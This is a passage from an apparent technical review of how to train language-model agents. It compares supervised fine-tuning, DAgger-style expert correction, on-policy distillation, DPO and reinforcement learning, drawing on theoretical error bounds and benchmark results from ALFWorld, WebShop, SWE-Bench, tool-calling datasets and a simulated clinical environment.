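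For agents, the better correction probably depends on what the model has to learn from the demonstrations. If it already knows an airline's tools and needs to use them more reliably, ignoring surprising tokens may filter out the demonstrator's quirks. If it has to learn a booking function with an unfamiliar name, it will initially assign the recorded call a very low probability, and will learn the call slowly under dynamic fine-tuning.

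## Do an imitator's mistakes compound over a long task?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives an agent examples only from situations that demonstrators encountered. If a mistake puts the agent in a situation they never encountered, such as having the wrong customer's reservation open, it has no example of how to continue, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. This is the main theoretical objection to imitation on long tasks.

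An agent is more likely to fail at a longer task even if its chance of error at each step stays the same. If it has a 2 percent chance per step of making an error it can't recover from, it will complete about 82 percent of 10-step tasks, 55 percent of 30-step tasks and 13 percent of 100-step tasks. The same arithmetic applies to agents trained by reinforcement learning, so it is an argument against imitation only if imitators have a higher error rate, or one that doesn't fall as tasks get longer.

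### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's shortfall, meaning how much worse it does than the expert, can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps and each step can cost up to 1 point. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the imitator picks a different action from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. Then

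$$\text{shortfall} \leq T^2 \epsilon$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal explanation. The imitator makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never gets back on track, it loses all $T-t+1$ steps from there on. When $\epsilon$ is small, adding this up over all possible values of $t$ gives about $T^2\epsilon/2$. With $\epsilon$ at 2 percent, the exact sums are:

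| Steps in the task | Chance of no mistake | Steps lost if the agent never recovers | Steps lost if each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 55% | 7.7 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 13% | 57.5 | 2.0 |

The square appears because the agent is penalized for every step it spends off course. A per-step penalty suits a self-driving car, which is in danger for as long as it is off the road. A booking agent usually gets one score at the end, so it can lose at most 1 point no matter how early it goes wrong. Its shortfall then grows at most in proportion to $T$, which is still bad on a 100-step task.

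Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's trajectories, as in SFT.
2. Let this policy attempt the task.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each situation the policy reached.
4. Add these answers to the dataset and train a new policy on all of it.
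5. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the policy opens the wrong reservation, the expert's answer is to go back and search again, and the dataset gains the example it lacked. The guarantee becomes

$$\text{shortfall} \leq u T \epsilon + \text{constant}$$

where $\epsilon$ now measures disagreement in the learner's own situations. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If an agent books the wrong day on a refundable ticket, an expert can fix it in a few steps, so $u$ is small. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain imitation. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no way of consulting the expert removes the square.

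They also point out a weakness in the example Ross and Bagnell used to support their bound. In that example, an imitator that errs at rate $\epsilon$ does very badly, but ordinary imitation would learn the task perfectly from a single demonstration. The bound describes performance at a given error rate, but not what error rate training will produce.

### Why longer tasks need not be harder to imitate

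Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, took up that question. They assume that the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the imitator's model is capable of representing the expert exactly. If the imitator trains on $N$ demonstrations with the usual logarithmic loss, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

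$$\text{shortfall} \leq 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies that the model could become. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a reward of at most 1, a million possible policies, 2,000 demonstrations and $\delta$ at 5 percent, the imitator falls short by at most 0.07, whether the task takes 10 steps or 1,000. A real language model could become vastly more than a million policies, so nobody should use the formula to forecast a success rate.

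The proof compares the imitator and the expert over whole attempts instead of single steps. Until they first disagree, they have taken the same actions and seen the same situations. The chance that they disagree somewhere in an attempt is therefore the same whichever of them is acting. An imitator that rarely disagrees with the expert on the expert's trajectories will also rarely disagree when it acts alone, and each attempt in which it does loses at most $R$.

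This changes the arithmetic at the start of the section, where the 13 percent success rate on 100-step tasks comes from assuming that the error rate per step stays at 2 percent. That rate can fall as tasks get longer, because longer demonstrations contain more decisions to learn from. If the imitator departs from the expert in 10 percent of attempts, for example, that is about 1 percent of steps on a 10-step task but only 0.1 percent on a 100-step task.

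Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these assumptions, DAgger and similar methods can't improve on plain imitation across all problems. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall stayed roughly level or fell slightly as they lengthened the task from 50 steps to 500.

### A small model imitating a large one

The common practice of training a small model on a much larger one's trajectories meets several of these assumptions. SFT minimizes the logarithmic loss. The model uses the same weights at every step, so the number of policies it can represent doesn't automatically grow with the length of the task. A single score between 0 and 1 at the end of the task keeps the total reward bounded.

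The teacher usually isn't deterministic, because language models pick their words partly at random. Foster and colleagues show that, with bounded reward, the bound for a random teacher still doesn't depend on the length of the task, but it shrinks more slowly as data is added. Cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many demonstrations, compared with ten times as many for a deterministic teacher. A developer can avoid this by having the teacher always take its most probable action, but the data will then be less varied.

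The assumption most likely to fail is that the student can represent the teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that it may not hold when a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student. They measure how far the student's distribution over whole trajectories is from the teacher's. Even if some version of the student comes close, ordinary training may produce one whose squared distance is larger by a factor proportional to the task's length. If the best available student has a squared distance of 0.001 on a 100-step task, the trained one could have a squared distance of 0.1, give or take a constant factor.

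This is again a worst case, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method that adds up a loss step by step has the same problem, including methods that consult an expert during training. Other methods can avoid it in principle, but they require too much computation to be practical.

A student may be unable to match its teacher because it is too small or because it has less information. If the teacher's prompt contained the full history of a task and the student's contains only the last few steps, the student lacks information that the teacher's choices depended on. The same is true when a developer gives the teacher extra guidelines and removes them before training the student.

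A task can also get more complicated as it gets longer. Foster and colleagues trained a small language model to close a series of nested brackets in the right order, and its shortfall did grow with length. They attribute this to the expert's policy, which had to be more complex to handle longer sequences. Agent work is probably more like closing brackets than like the robot's walking, which repeats the same motion, because a 100-step software repair usually involves more files and more interacting decisions than a 10-step one.

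### What failed attempts look like

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far imitators drift from the model they imitate. Two open models trained on bug fixes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the same 10 problems as their teacher, 50 times each. The researchers converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between the students' histories and the teacher's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that.

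So the students end up in different situations from their teacher. The measurement doesn't show that they perform worse there, since two competent programmers could also take different steps to fix the same bug.

He, Chang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *PivotOPD* that early mistakes matter. They ran three open models on 140 tasks in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, with a limit of 30 turns. After every action, a program with access to the full game state computed the shortest route to success. In 59 percent of failed attempts, the agent took at least one action that lengthened this route or made the task impossible. The first such mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12, and the agents then used up their remaining turns without recovering.

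The researchers replayed 72 of these failures by the smallest model:

| What the researchers changed | Success rate of the replays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% |
| Corrected one later turn | 17% |
| Corrected the first mistake | 59% |
| Left the mistake and corrected the next two turns | 58% |

Most of the mistakes were recoverable, but the agent had not learned how to recover. DAgger should help here, because $u$ is small and the learner lacks examples of recovery. However, these models had no special training on ALFWorld, so the experiment shows how agents fail in general, not how imitation affects them.

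### What a reward model adds to the same data

RLHF also trains a model on its own attempts, with a reward model in place of an expert. But if the reward model learned from a fixed set of preference pairs, it isn't obvious what the extra stage can contribute, because sampling from the policy doesn't create new human judgments.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove theorems about this puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The derivation of DPO pairs every policy with a reward model and every reward model with a best policy. RLHF fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy against it, while DPO fits the policy directly. Both methods reach the same policy if the reward models under consideration are exactly those that correspond to the available policies, provided that both find their best solutions and the model can represent them.

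They prove a related result about SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as the better response and the model's own attempt as the worse one. In one variant, SPIN's average update is identical to that of SFT, because the model's own attempts contribute a policy gradient in which every attempt gets the same reward, and that gradient averages to zero.

In practice, the two-stage approach does better. Swamy and colleagues trained open models to summarize posts in two ways, using the same starting model, human comparisons and DPO loss for both. The offline version trained directly on the human pairs. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model fitted to the same human pairs ranked them, and the model trained on the best and worst. The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher. Adding an online round after offline DPO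 also improved the model, with no new human data.

Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that do well under that rule. DPO learns the policy directly, so it has to learn the value of each next word given everything that could follow it. As evidence, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

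They then removed the advantage on purpose by limiting summaries to two words, which made writing about as simple as judging. Online training then added about 1 point at best. It also added nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human summary. A judge would have to memorize those summaries to predict that score, and a model that had memorized them could write them out. Nearly tripling the number of posts used in online training barely helped, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from the extra samples alone.

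These tests fit the explanation well, though they all involve short texts. Swamy and colleagues predict a larger advantage for agents but don't test it.

### When judging an agent is easier than being one

If good tests exist, running them to check a software repair is far easier than finding the bug. A WebShop purchase is also easier to check than to make, because a judge compares one product with a list of conditions while the agent has to search through more than a million products. In the Friday flight example, a judge can easily check whether the agent looked up the fee before rebooking, as the rule requires, provided that the judge sees the whole trajectory.

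The difference is small when a task involves a single decision. A reward model needs much the same knowledge as the agent to judge whether the agent picked the right tool for a request. The difference may also be small for a long research report, since a careful judge would have to check the sources again.

Agents also differ from summarizers in ways the equivalence theorems don't account for. A summarizer only adds words to a page, so the result of each action is known in advance. An agent that tries a new command learns how the software responds, which may not be recorded in any fixed dataset. If a program then checks the result, its score is also new information, unlike a score from a reward model fitted to old data. An agent can also often undo a mistake, for example by going back to the search page, so it benefits more than a summarizer from practice at recovering. The theorems are therefore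 weak evidence against reinforcement learning on real environment rewards.

### Supervision in the learner's own situations

Practice on the model's own attempts doesn't require a reward, however. In *on-policy distillation*, the student attempts the task and a teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token in the situations the student reached. As *SAGE-OPD* (2026) describes the standard version, training reduces the KL divergence between student and teacher along the student's trajectories:

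$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{j} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_j)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid h_j)\big)\right]$$

Here $h_j$ is everything the student has seen and written before its $j$th action. This method is close to DAgger, but it uses a full set of probabilities instead of a single expert answer. It also gives the student feedback on every token, whereas an outcome reward gives one number for the whole attempt.

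The method works well on single-answer reasoning problems but has trouble with agents. According to *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026), a student's early errors also make the teacher's later advice worse, presumably because the teacher rarely reaches such situations itself. In that paper, the teacher intervenes during the attempt to return the student to more familiar situations. *TCOD* (2026) gradually changes how much of the trajectory the student trains on, and *SAGE-OPD* applies the teacher's advice only at selected turns. *ATOD* (2026) addresses the limit set by the teacher's own ability.

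He and colleagues found a more basic problem, which is that training can remove a mistake without teaching the right action. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher was a copy of the student given extra information. Failures fell from 79 to 56 percent of tasks, but failures that involved a wrong turn fell only from 51 to 49 percent. Training almost eliminated the original mistakes, cutting their typical probability from 0.999 to less than 0.00001. But the right action still had a probability below 1 percent in every case, so the agent mostly switched to other wrong actions. This loss adjusts only what the student already does, so it teaches very little about actions the student almost never tries.

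Their own method, PivotOPD, has a larger model read each attempt, identify likely mistakes, and name the right action for that turn and the next one or two. A copy of the student sees the recovery action as a hint and writes a response that leads to it. The student then trains on that response without the hint, much as it would on a demonstration. PivotOPD also includes reinforcement learning on outcomes. With the 8-billion-parameter student, it reached 93.0 percent on ALFWorld, against 90.8 for the best of 13 alternatives, and 81.9 percent on WebShop, against 79.7. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, it raised another model's success rate by 3.2 points, while standard distillation added 0.2.

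Practicing recovery helped more on WebShop than on ALFWorld. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the full method scored 73.7 percent on ALFWorld, compared with 72.5 percent for a version that taught the agent only to avoid mistakes. On WebShop, adding recovery practice raised the best validation score by 21.5 points.

Lauffer and colleagues stayed closer to ordinary SFT. A student starts to fix a bug, and at a random point in the first 30 turns a stronger model takes over and finishes the job. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate the bug before the stronger model took over and fixed it. The researchers kept only the attempts that passed all the tests, and they trained the student only on the expert's part. The results on SWE-Bench Verified for a student with 32 billion parameters were:

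| Additional training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 full expert trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 full expert trajectories | 40.0% |
| The same kind of mixture, but also training on the student's part | 31.8% |

The best mixture resolved 20 more issues out of 500 than expert trajectories alone, with slightly less data. That could partly be luck, but the smaller mixture also beat the 3,000 expert trajectories with about two thirds as much data. Including the student's own actions in training erased nearly all of the gain. Training only on the student's complete successful trajectories made this model much worse, although a similar approach had helped in AppWorld. The benefit here therefore came from training on what an expert does in situations the student gets into.

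The quality of the takeovers also mattered. About 4 percent of them passed the tests but contained long loops, such as reading the same file over and over. Leaving these in lowered the result from 40.0 to 36.4 percent.

These methods are still largely supervised, so the danger of compounding mistakes is more an argument against relying only on an expert's flawless trajectories than against SFT itself. But the methods need an environment in which the student can make its mistakes and a teacher available to correct them. An airline that has only logs of its clerks at work can still keep the conversations in which a clerk opened the wrong reservation, noticed and went back. If it masks the wrong step, as *FaithEyes* does, the agent gets some examples of recovery, though from the clerks' mistakes and not its own.

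## Which method performs best on the tasks it was trained for

Theory can explain why imitation might fail on long tasks, but it can't predict which method will score higher, so researchers train copies of the same model in different ways and test them on the same tasks. Their results conflict, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beating reinforcement learning in nearly every test in one study and trailing it by 15 points in another.

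### ETO and the collapse of PPO

In 2024, Song and colleagues compared several ways of training Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model. Each began with SFT on expert trajectories, between 1,483 and 3,321 per environment. One version received no further training. For a second, they added the model's own successful trajectories to the expert data. A third continued with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that preceded GRPO.

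The last version used the paper's own method, exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), which applies DPO to pairs that each combine an expert's trajectory with the agent's attempt at the same task. The table gives average rewards out of 100. "New" tasks are variations absent from training, such as boiling lead instead of water.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
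|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT, adding own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| SFT, then PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, then ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

In every column, SFT accounts for most of the improvement and ETO adds to it. ETO solves 12 more of the 140 familiar ALFWorld tasks than SFT does. Its 12-point gain over SFT on new ScienceWorld tasks is stronger evidence, because it comes from 241 tasks and is far larger than the gain from adding the model's own successes to the training data.

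PPO slightly improved the agent's performance on WebShop but cut it by nearly two thirds on familiar ALFWorld tasks. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to the instability of reinforcement learning, made worse by ALFWorld's all-or-nothing reward.

ETO was also somewhat fragile. On ALFWorld, a second round of attempts and training left the agent worse than SFT alone. The researchers suspect overfitting, since every round used the same tasks and expert trajectories. They also tried training on pairs of single actions instead of whole trajectories, which cut the WebShop reward to 8.3. Much gentler training settings brought it back to 62.8, about where it was before.

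### The same environments two years later

Reinforcement learning has improved a great deal since then. *DPEPO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists success rates for a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. Among the reinforcement learning methods, GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, GiGPO also compares individual steps, and RLVMR adds rewards for the agent's reasoning along the way.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new variations | ScienceWorld, new kinds of task |
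|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 70.3 | 74.2 | 62.5 | 40.6 | 28.1 |
| GRPO | 77.6 | 77.3 | 49.1 | 30.1 | 26.6 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 90.2 | 53.4 | 25.2 | 25.8 |
| RLVMR | 91.4 | 91.8 | 67.2 | 43.0 | 32.2 |
| DPEPO, SFT stage only | 93.6 | 97.8 | 66.5 | 62.2 | 48.1 |
| DPEPO, both stages | 98.6 | 97.8 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 51.0 |

On ALFWorld, GiGPO beats ETO by 16 to 20 points with the same starting model, so better algorithms explain much of the progress since 2024. On ScienceWorld, however, ETO beats both GRPO and GiGPO on all three sets of tasks. ETO starts from expert demonstrations, whereas GRPO and GiGPO apparently had no supervised stage. ScienceWorld's tasks are longer, so a model that has seen no demonstrations probably succeeds too rarely to learn much from its own attempts.

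DPEPO is Zhang and colleagues' own method. Its agent acts in up to four copies of the environment at once and succeeds if it reaches the goal in any of them. This gives it several chances at each task, so the comparison with the other methods is unfair. A real booking system wouldn't allow these extra attempts.

The two DPEPO rows can be compared with each other, though, because both agents worked under the same conditions. For the SFT stage, a stronger model wrote about 500 trajectories for ALFWorld and 1,000 for ScienceWorld, based on five that the researchers made by hand. These demonstrations were good enough to leave little for reinforcement learning to add. After that stage, the agent solved seven more of the 140 familiar ALFWorld tasks and no more of the new ones, and scored between 0.1 and 4.3 points higher on ScienceWorld.

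### Learning to diagnose patients

Reinforcement learning did much better in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The study's agent reads a patient's complaint, orders tests one at a time, and decides when to give a diagnosis. A second language model, trained on hospital records, generates a plausible result for any test the agent orders.

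For the SFT version, the researchers turned all their training cases into dialogues and trained the model to imitate them. The reinforcement-learning version imitated only a small subset of these dialogues, to learn the format, and then trained in the simulator with rewards for a correct diagnosis, for ordering the tests in the patient's record, and for using fewer turns. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

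| Model | No training | SFT on all cases | SFT on a small subset | Small subset, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.93 | 45.33 | 36.13 | 61.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.60 | 47.07 | 32.00 | 53.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.93 | 47.60 | 35.47 | 62.67 |

Qiu and colleagues extended SFT to ten passes through the data, but performance leveled off after the third and the gap remained. They argue that a hospital record includes only the tests doctors ordered, so a model trained to imitate those records never learns what a different choice would have revealed.

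Their more detailed results for the 7-billion-parameter model complicate that argument. The SFT agent ordered 51 percent of the tests in the patient's record, and the reinforcement-learning agent ordered 47 percent. When the researchers rewarded only the diagnosis, it ordered just 34 percent and still diagnosed 60.4 percent of patients correctly. So the improvement didn't come from ordering more of the tests that the doctors had ordered. The agent may have learned to interpret results better, or to choose other tests that were just as informative.

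The reinforcement-learning agent may also have learned patterns specific to the simulator. The simulator generates each result from a profile that includes the patient's final diagnosis, so its results may point to the diagnosis more plainly than real ones would. Only this agent practiced on such results, and the researchers tested both agents in the same simulator. When making single decisions from real observations, the larger agent correctly diagnosed 92.57 percent of cases from outside sources, compared with 87.06 percent for GPT-4o. This is reassuring about the agent, but we can't tell from it how the SFT version would have done on those cases.

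### SFT wins on recorded tool calls

The broadest comparison favors SFT. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, trained Qwen3 models of six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each test example gives the model a list of tools and a request, and the model must write the right tool calls or recognize that it should make none. For example, if a customer asks about the fee for changing reservation K7, the model must call the fee-lookup function with "K7."

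They used three public datasets:

- **xLAM** has 56,443 training examples, all of them single requests, and more than half require several calls at once.
- **ToolACE** has 9,715 examples, and in 56 percent of them the right response is to make no call.
- **Glaive** has 46,204 examples, mostly longer conversations, and 73 percent require no call.

Laskar and colleagues compared SFT, GRPO and a combination that used SFT on half of the examples and GRPO on the other half. For SFT, they used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For GRPO, they had the model write eight responses to each example and gave partial credit for a valid format, the right tool and the right arguments.

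The final test gave no partial credit. A response counted only if it reproduced every recorded call, apart from trivial differences such as capitalization. Averaging the published scores over the six model sizes gives these percentages for models tested on the dataset they were trained on:

| Dataset | No training | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 73.7 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 84.4 |
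| ToolACE | 26.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 | 27.8 |
| Glaive | 44.1 | 46.7 | 46.3 | 44.3 |

Across six model sizes and three datasets, SFT performed best in 15 of the 18 settings, GRPO in two and the combination of the two in one. Both of GRPO's wins were on Glaive, by less than half a point. SFT was also the only method that never left a model worse than before training. SFT's lead on xLAM shrank as models grew, from 6.4 points for the smallest to 2.9 for the largest.

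GRPO used substantially more computing per example than SFT, so unequal computing can't explain SFT's lead. The use of LoRA matters more. Laskar and colleagues also tested ordinary SFT, which adjusts all the weights, on the 4-billion-parameter model. It scored 80.4 percent on xLAM, 22.8 on ToolACE and 44.1 on Glaive, below GRPO on all three. Comparing GRPO only with ordinary SFT would therefore have favored reinforcement learning, though this may not hold at other model sizes.

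### What happens on a different dataset

Laskar and colleagues also tested each model on datasets other than the one it was trained on. Of 54 such settings, GRPO was best in 29, SFT in 19 and the combination in six. GRPO's average lead over SFT was less than one point.

Both figures understate GRPO's advantage on unfamiliar data, because in 18 of the 54 settings the models were trained on a mixture of all three datasets and had already seen examples like those in the test. Across the other 36 settings, GRPO won outright in 25 and led SFT by an average of 1.4 points.

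Individual results also vary widely around the average. After training on Glaive, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 72.8 percent on xLAM with GRPO and 43.5 percent with SFT. After training on ToolACE, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.4 percent on xLAM with GRPO and 75.5 percent with SFT. In both cases, the lower-scoring method left the model at least 24 points worse than no training. One possible cause is that Glaive and ToolACE contain many examples in which the model should make no call, while every xLAM example requires at least one. A model that learned to call tools too rarely would score very badly on xLAM.

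GRPO outperformed SFT in 21 of the 24 settings that used xLAM or Glaive as training data, but in only four of the 12 that used ToolACE. Neither method reliably protects a model from an unsuitable dataset. Training on the mixture was safer. With SFT, the model trained on the mixture scored within about five points of the specialized model on xLAM and within one point on Glaive and ToolACE, and it avoided the collapse on xLAM.

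### DPO against the same amount of extra SFT

The PAPRIKA experiments did not show how much of the gain from DPO after SFT came simply from more training. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with a different agent.

The agent solves reasoning problems using Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. To show that a conclusion follows from some premises, the agent writes out the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If they can't all be true, the conclusion follows. The agent can read Z3's output, correct its statements and try again.

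A teacher model attempted each training problem several times. For SFT, the researchers used the attempts that reached a correct answer with sound logical support. For DPO, they paired these with attempts that failed or that reached the right answer with weak support. Reaching the right answer with weak support is like rebooking a customer's flight without first checking the fee.

They tested the agents four times on each of 7,254 problems. "All four" is the percentage of problems that an agent solved every time.

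| Model size | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: SFT | Accuracy: SFT, then DPO | All four: untrained | All four: SFT | All four: SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 85.6 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 64.1 | 89.2 | 91.7 |
| 9 billion | 94.8 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 85.8 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| 27 billion | 99.1 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 97.7 | 97.1 | 98.6 |

DPO improved every result, but most of the two smaller models' gains came from SFT. SFT made the largest model slightly worse, and DPO then raised it above its original performance.

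For the smallest model, the researchers then replaced the DPO stage with further SFT that used the same amount of computing. On five difficult tests, the agent solved 40.9 percent of problems in all four attempts after the first SFT stage, 43.9 percent after DPO and 44.0 percent after the extra SFT. Average accuracy was slightly higher with DPO, at 60.3 percent versus 59.1 percent with the extra SFT. More SFT therefore produced most of the gain that had seemed to come from preference pairs.

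DPO may have improved the quality of the logic more than it improved accuracy. Compared with SFT, it raised the share of correct answers that had proper support from Z3 by 3.6 to 5.0 points, while accuracy on the same tests rose by only about half a point. This is consistent with the training pairs, which ranked well-supported answers above poorly supported ones. The published comparison with extra SFT measured only accuracy, so it is unclear whether extra SFT would have improved the support as well.

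### Known answers and discovered paths

The tool-calling and diagnosis results suggest that SFT does best when the developer knows the right action in advance, and reward-based training does best when the agent has to work out what to do as it acts. For example, a customer's question about a change fee makes the right function call clear, whereas a doctor's choice of a third test depends on the results of the first two. The AppWorld results described earlier also fit this pattern, since reinforcement learning beat repeated SFT and the trained agent found many different ways to reach the same goal.

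ScienceWorld is an exception to this rule. Its agents must explore rooms and run experiments, yet ETO, which combines demonstrations with preference pairs, beat both GRPO and GiGPO. The rule doesn't account for whether the model can succeed at all before training. Qwen2.5-7B completed about 15 percent of ALFWorld tasks without training, and the medical agent diagnosed 36 percent of patients correctly before it began practicing, so both had successes to learn from. When a model almost never succeeds at a task, demonstrations are more useful, even if the task has many possible routes.

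The method of scoring also matters. SFT trains a model to reproduce recorded text, and the tool-calling test measured just that. A model that sensibly looked up the customer's reservation before the fee would score zero unless the record had the same order. In the medical study, the reinforcement-learning agent was rewarded in training for the same things the test measured. But a close match between reward and test doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning wins. Laskar and colleagues used the same scoring program for both, and GRPO still lost.

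A cleaner experiment would run the tool calls and score each model both on whether its calls matched the recorded ones and on whether it completed the task. If SFT led only on the first score, its lead would be a result of the scoring method.

Until someone does this, a narrower rule fits the evidence better. SFT is hard to beat when the demonstrations contain nearly everything the test checks. Reward-based training helps most when the model already succeeds sometimes and the demonstrations leave out much of what it needs to know, such as what happens after a choice they don't show.

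### Why SFT usually comes first

Many developers use SFT first and then reinforcement learning. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes the usual reasoning, which is that SFT gives the agent a stable set of basic skills and reinforcement learning then improves its planning and its recovery from errors. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also describes this sequence as common for models that use tools.

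Starting with SFT also makes it less likely that every practice attempt fails. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially scarce when a model is new to a subject or style of reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) says that SFT often needs relatively few examples because it gives feedback on every token.

The first stage, SFT, can also teach a model when to reason. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports using SFT to teach the model to reason between actions instead of only at the start, so it can revise its plan after reading a tool's output. Reinforcement learning can then refine this pattern of reasoning.

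*IQuest-Q1* describes a more complicated sequence. Its developers started from an SFT model and used reinforcement learning to train separate expert models for coding, general agent work and other areas. They then went back to the SFT model and trained it to match the experts on its own attempts, which produced the final model.

Song and colleagues tested preference training without first doing SFT on expert demonstrations. On WebShop, the untrained Llama-2 model's average reward was 17.9, and DPO on pairs of its own attempts lowered it to 12.5. SFT on the model's own successes raised the reward to 48.4, and adding DPO after that raised it to 51.2. ETO, which starts with SFT on expert demonstrations, reached 67.4. DPO alone probably didn't help because most pairs from an untrained model contain two poor attempts, and learning to prefer the better one doesn't teach the model how to do the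 task.

### How the first stage shapes the second

A model's score after SFT is a poor predictor of its score after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, using one tool to enlarge part of an image and another to run code. They built three SFT datasets, each with 2,000 trajectories and about the same total length. Tool-using examples contained one call in the first dataset, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. The three resulting models then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers.

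| Calls per tool-using example | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Share of attempts using a tool, after SFT | Share using a tool, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| 2–3 | 47.4% | 67.7% | 58.5% | 20.8% |
| 4 or more | 43.5% | 66.2% | 50.6% | 5.4% |

The three models finished with almost the same accuracy but worked very differently. The model whose demonstrations contained the most tool calls almost stopped using tools.

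Hu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of reinforcement learning. Let $I$ be the share of attempts that use a tool, $C$ the success rate of those attempts, and $D$ the success rate of the rest. The average success rate is $A = IC + (1-I)D$. Suppose training changes the probability of each attempt in proportion to its reward minus $A$. Adding up the changes for all attempts that use a tool gives

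$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(C-A) = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

Tool use therefore grows only if attempts that use tools succeed more often than attempts that don't. After SFT on the examples with four or more calls, the model's accuracy was 43.5 percent with tools available and 63.5 percent without them, a gap that would lead reinforcement learning to discourage tool use.

The fee check in the earlier GRPO example depends on the same kind of difference. SFT can teach a careful step, but reinforcement learning on outcomes alone will preserve that step only if it improves the outcomes.

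Better SFT demonstrations can make tools more useful to a model. In Hu and colleagues' data, examples with many tool calls averaged only 161 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 623 in examples with one call. They kept 320 of the 2,000 trajectories, choosing the tool-using examples with the most reasoning per call, and repeated them to keep the total amount of SFT about the same. Accuracy after reinforcement learning rose from 66.2 to 69.8 percent, and tools now helped the model slightly instead of hurting it.

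The reasoning explains only part of that gain, because a random selection of examples with a similar mix of sources, tools, call counts and lengths reached 68.4 percent. Still, when the researchers cut about half of the reasoning before each call in a larger selection, accuracy after reinforcement learning fell from 67.9 to 65.9 percent, even though they repeated the shortened examples more often to compensate.

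### When both stages share one dataset

Although SFT is a useful first stage, SFT followed by GRPO was best in only one of the 18 tool-calling settings, largely because of how Laskar and colleagues divided the data. To train every method on the same examples, they used half the data for the SFT stage and the other half for GRPO. The SFT stage also made only one pass through its half, whereas SFT alone made two passes through the whole dataset, so the combined method got a quarter as much supervised training.

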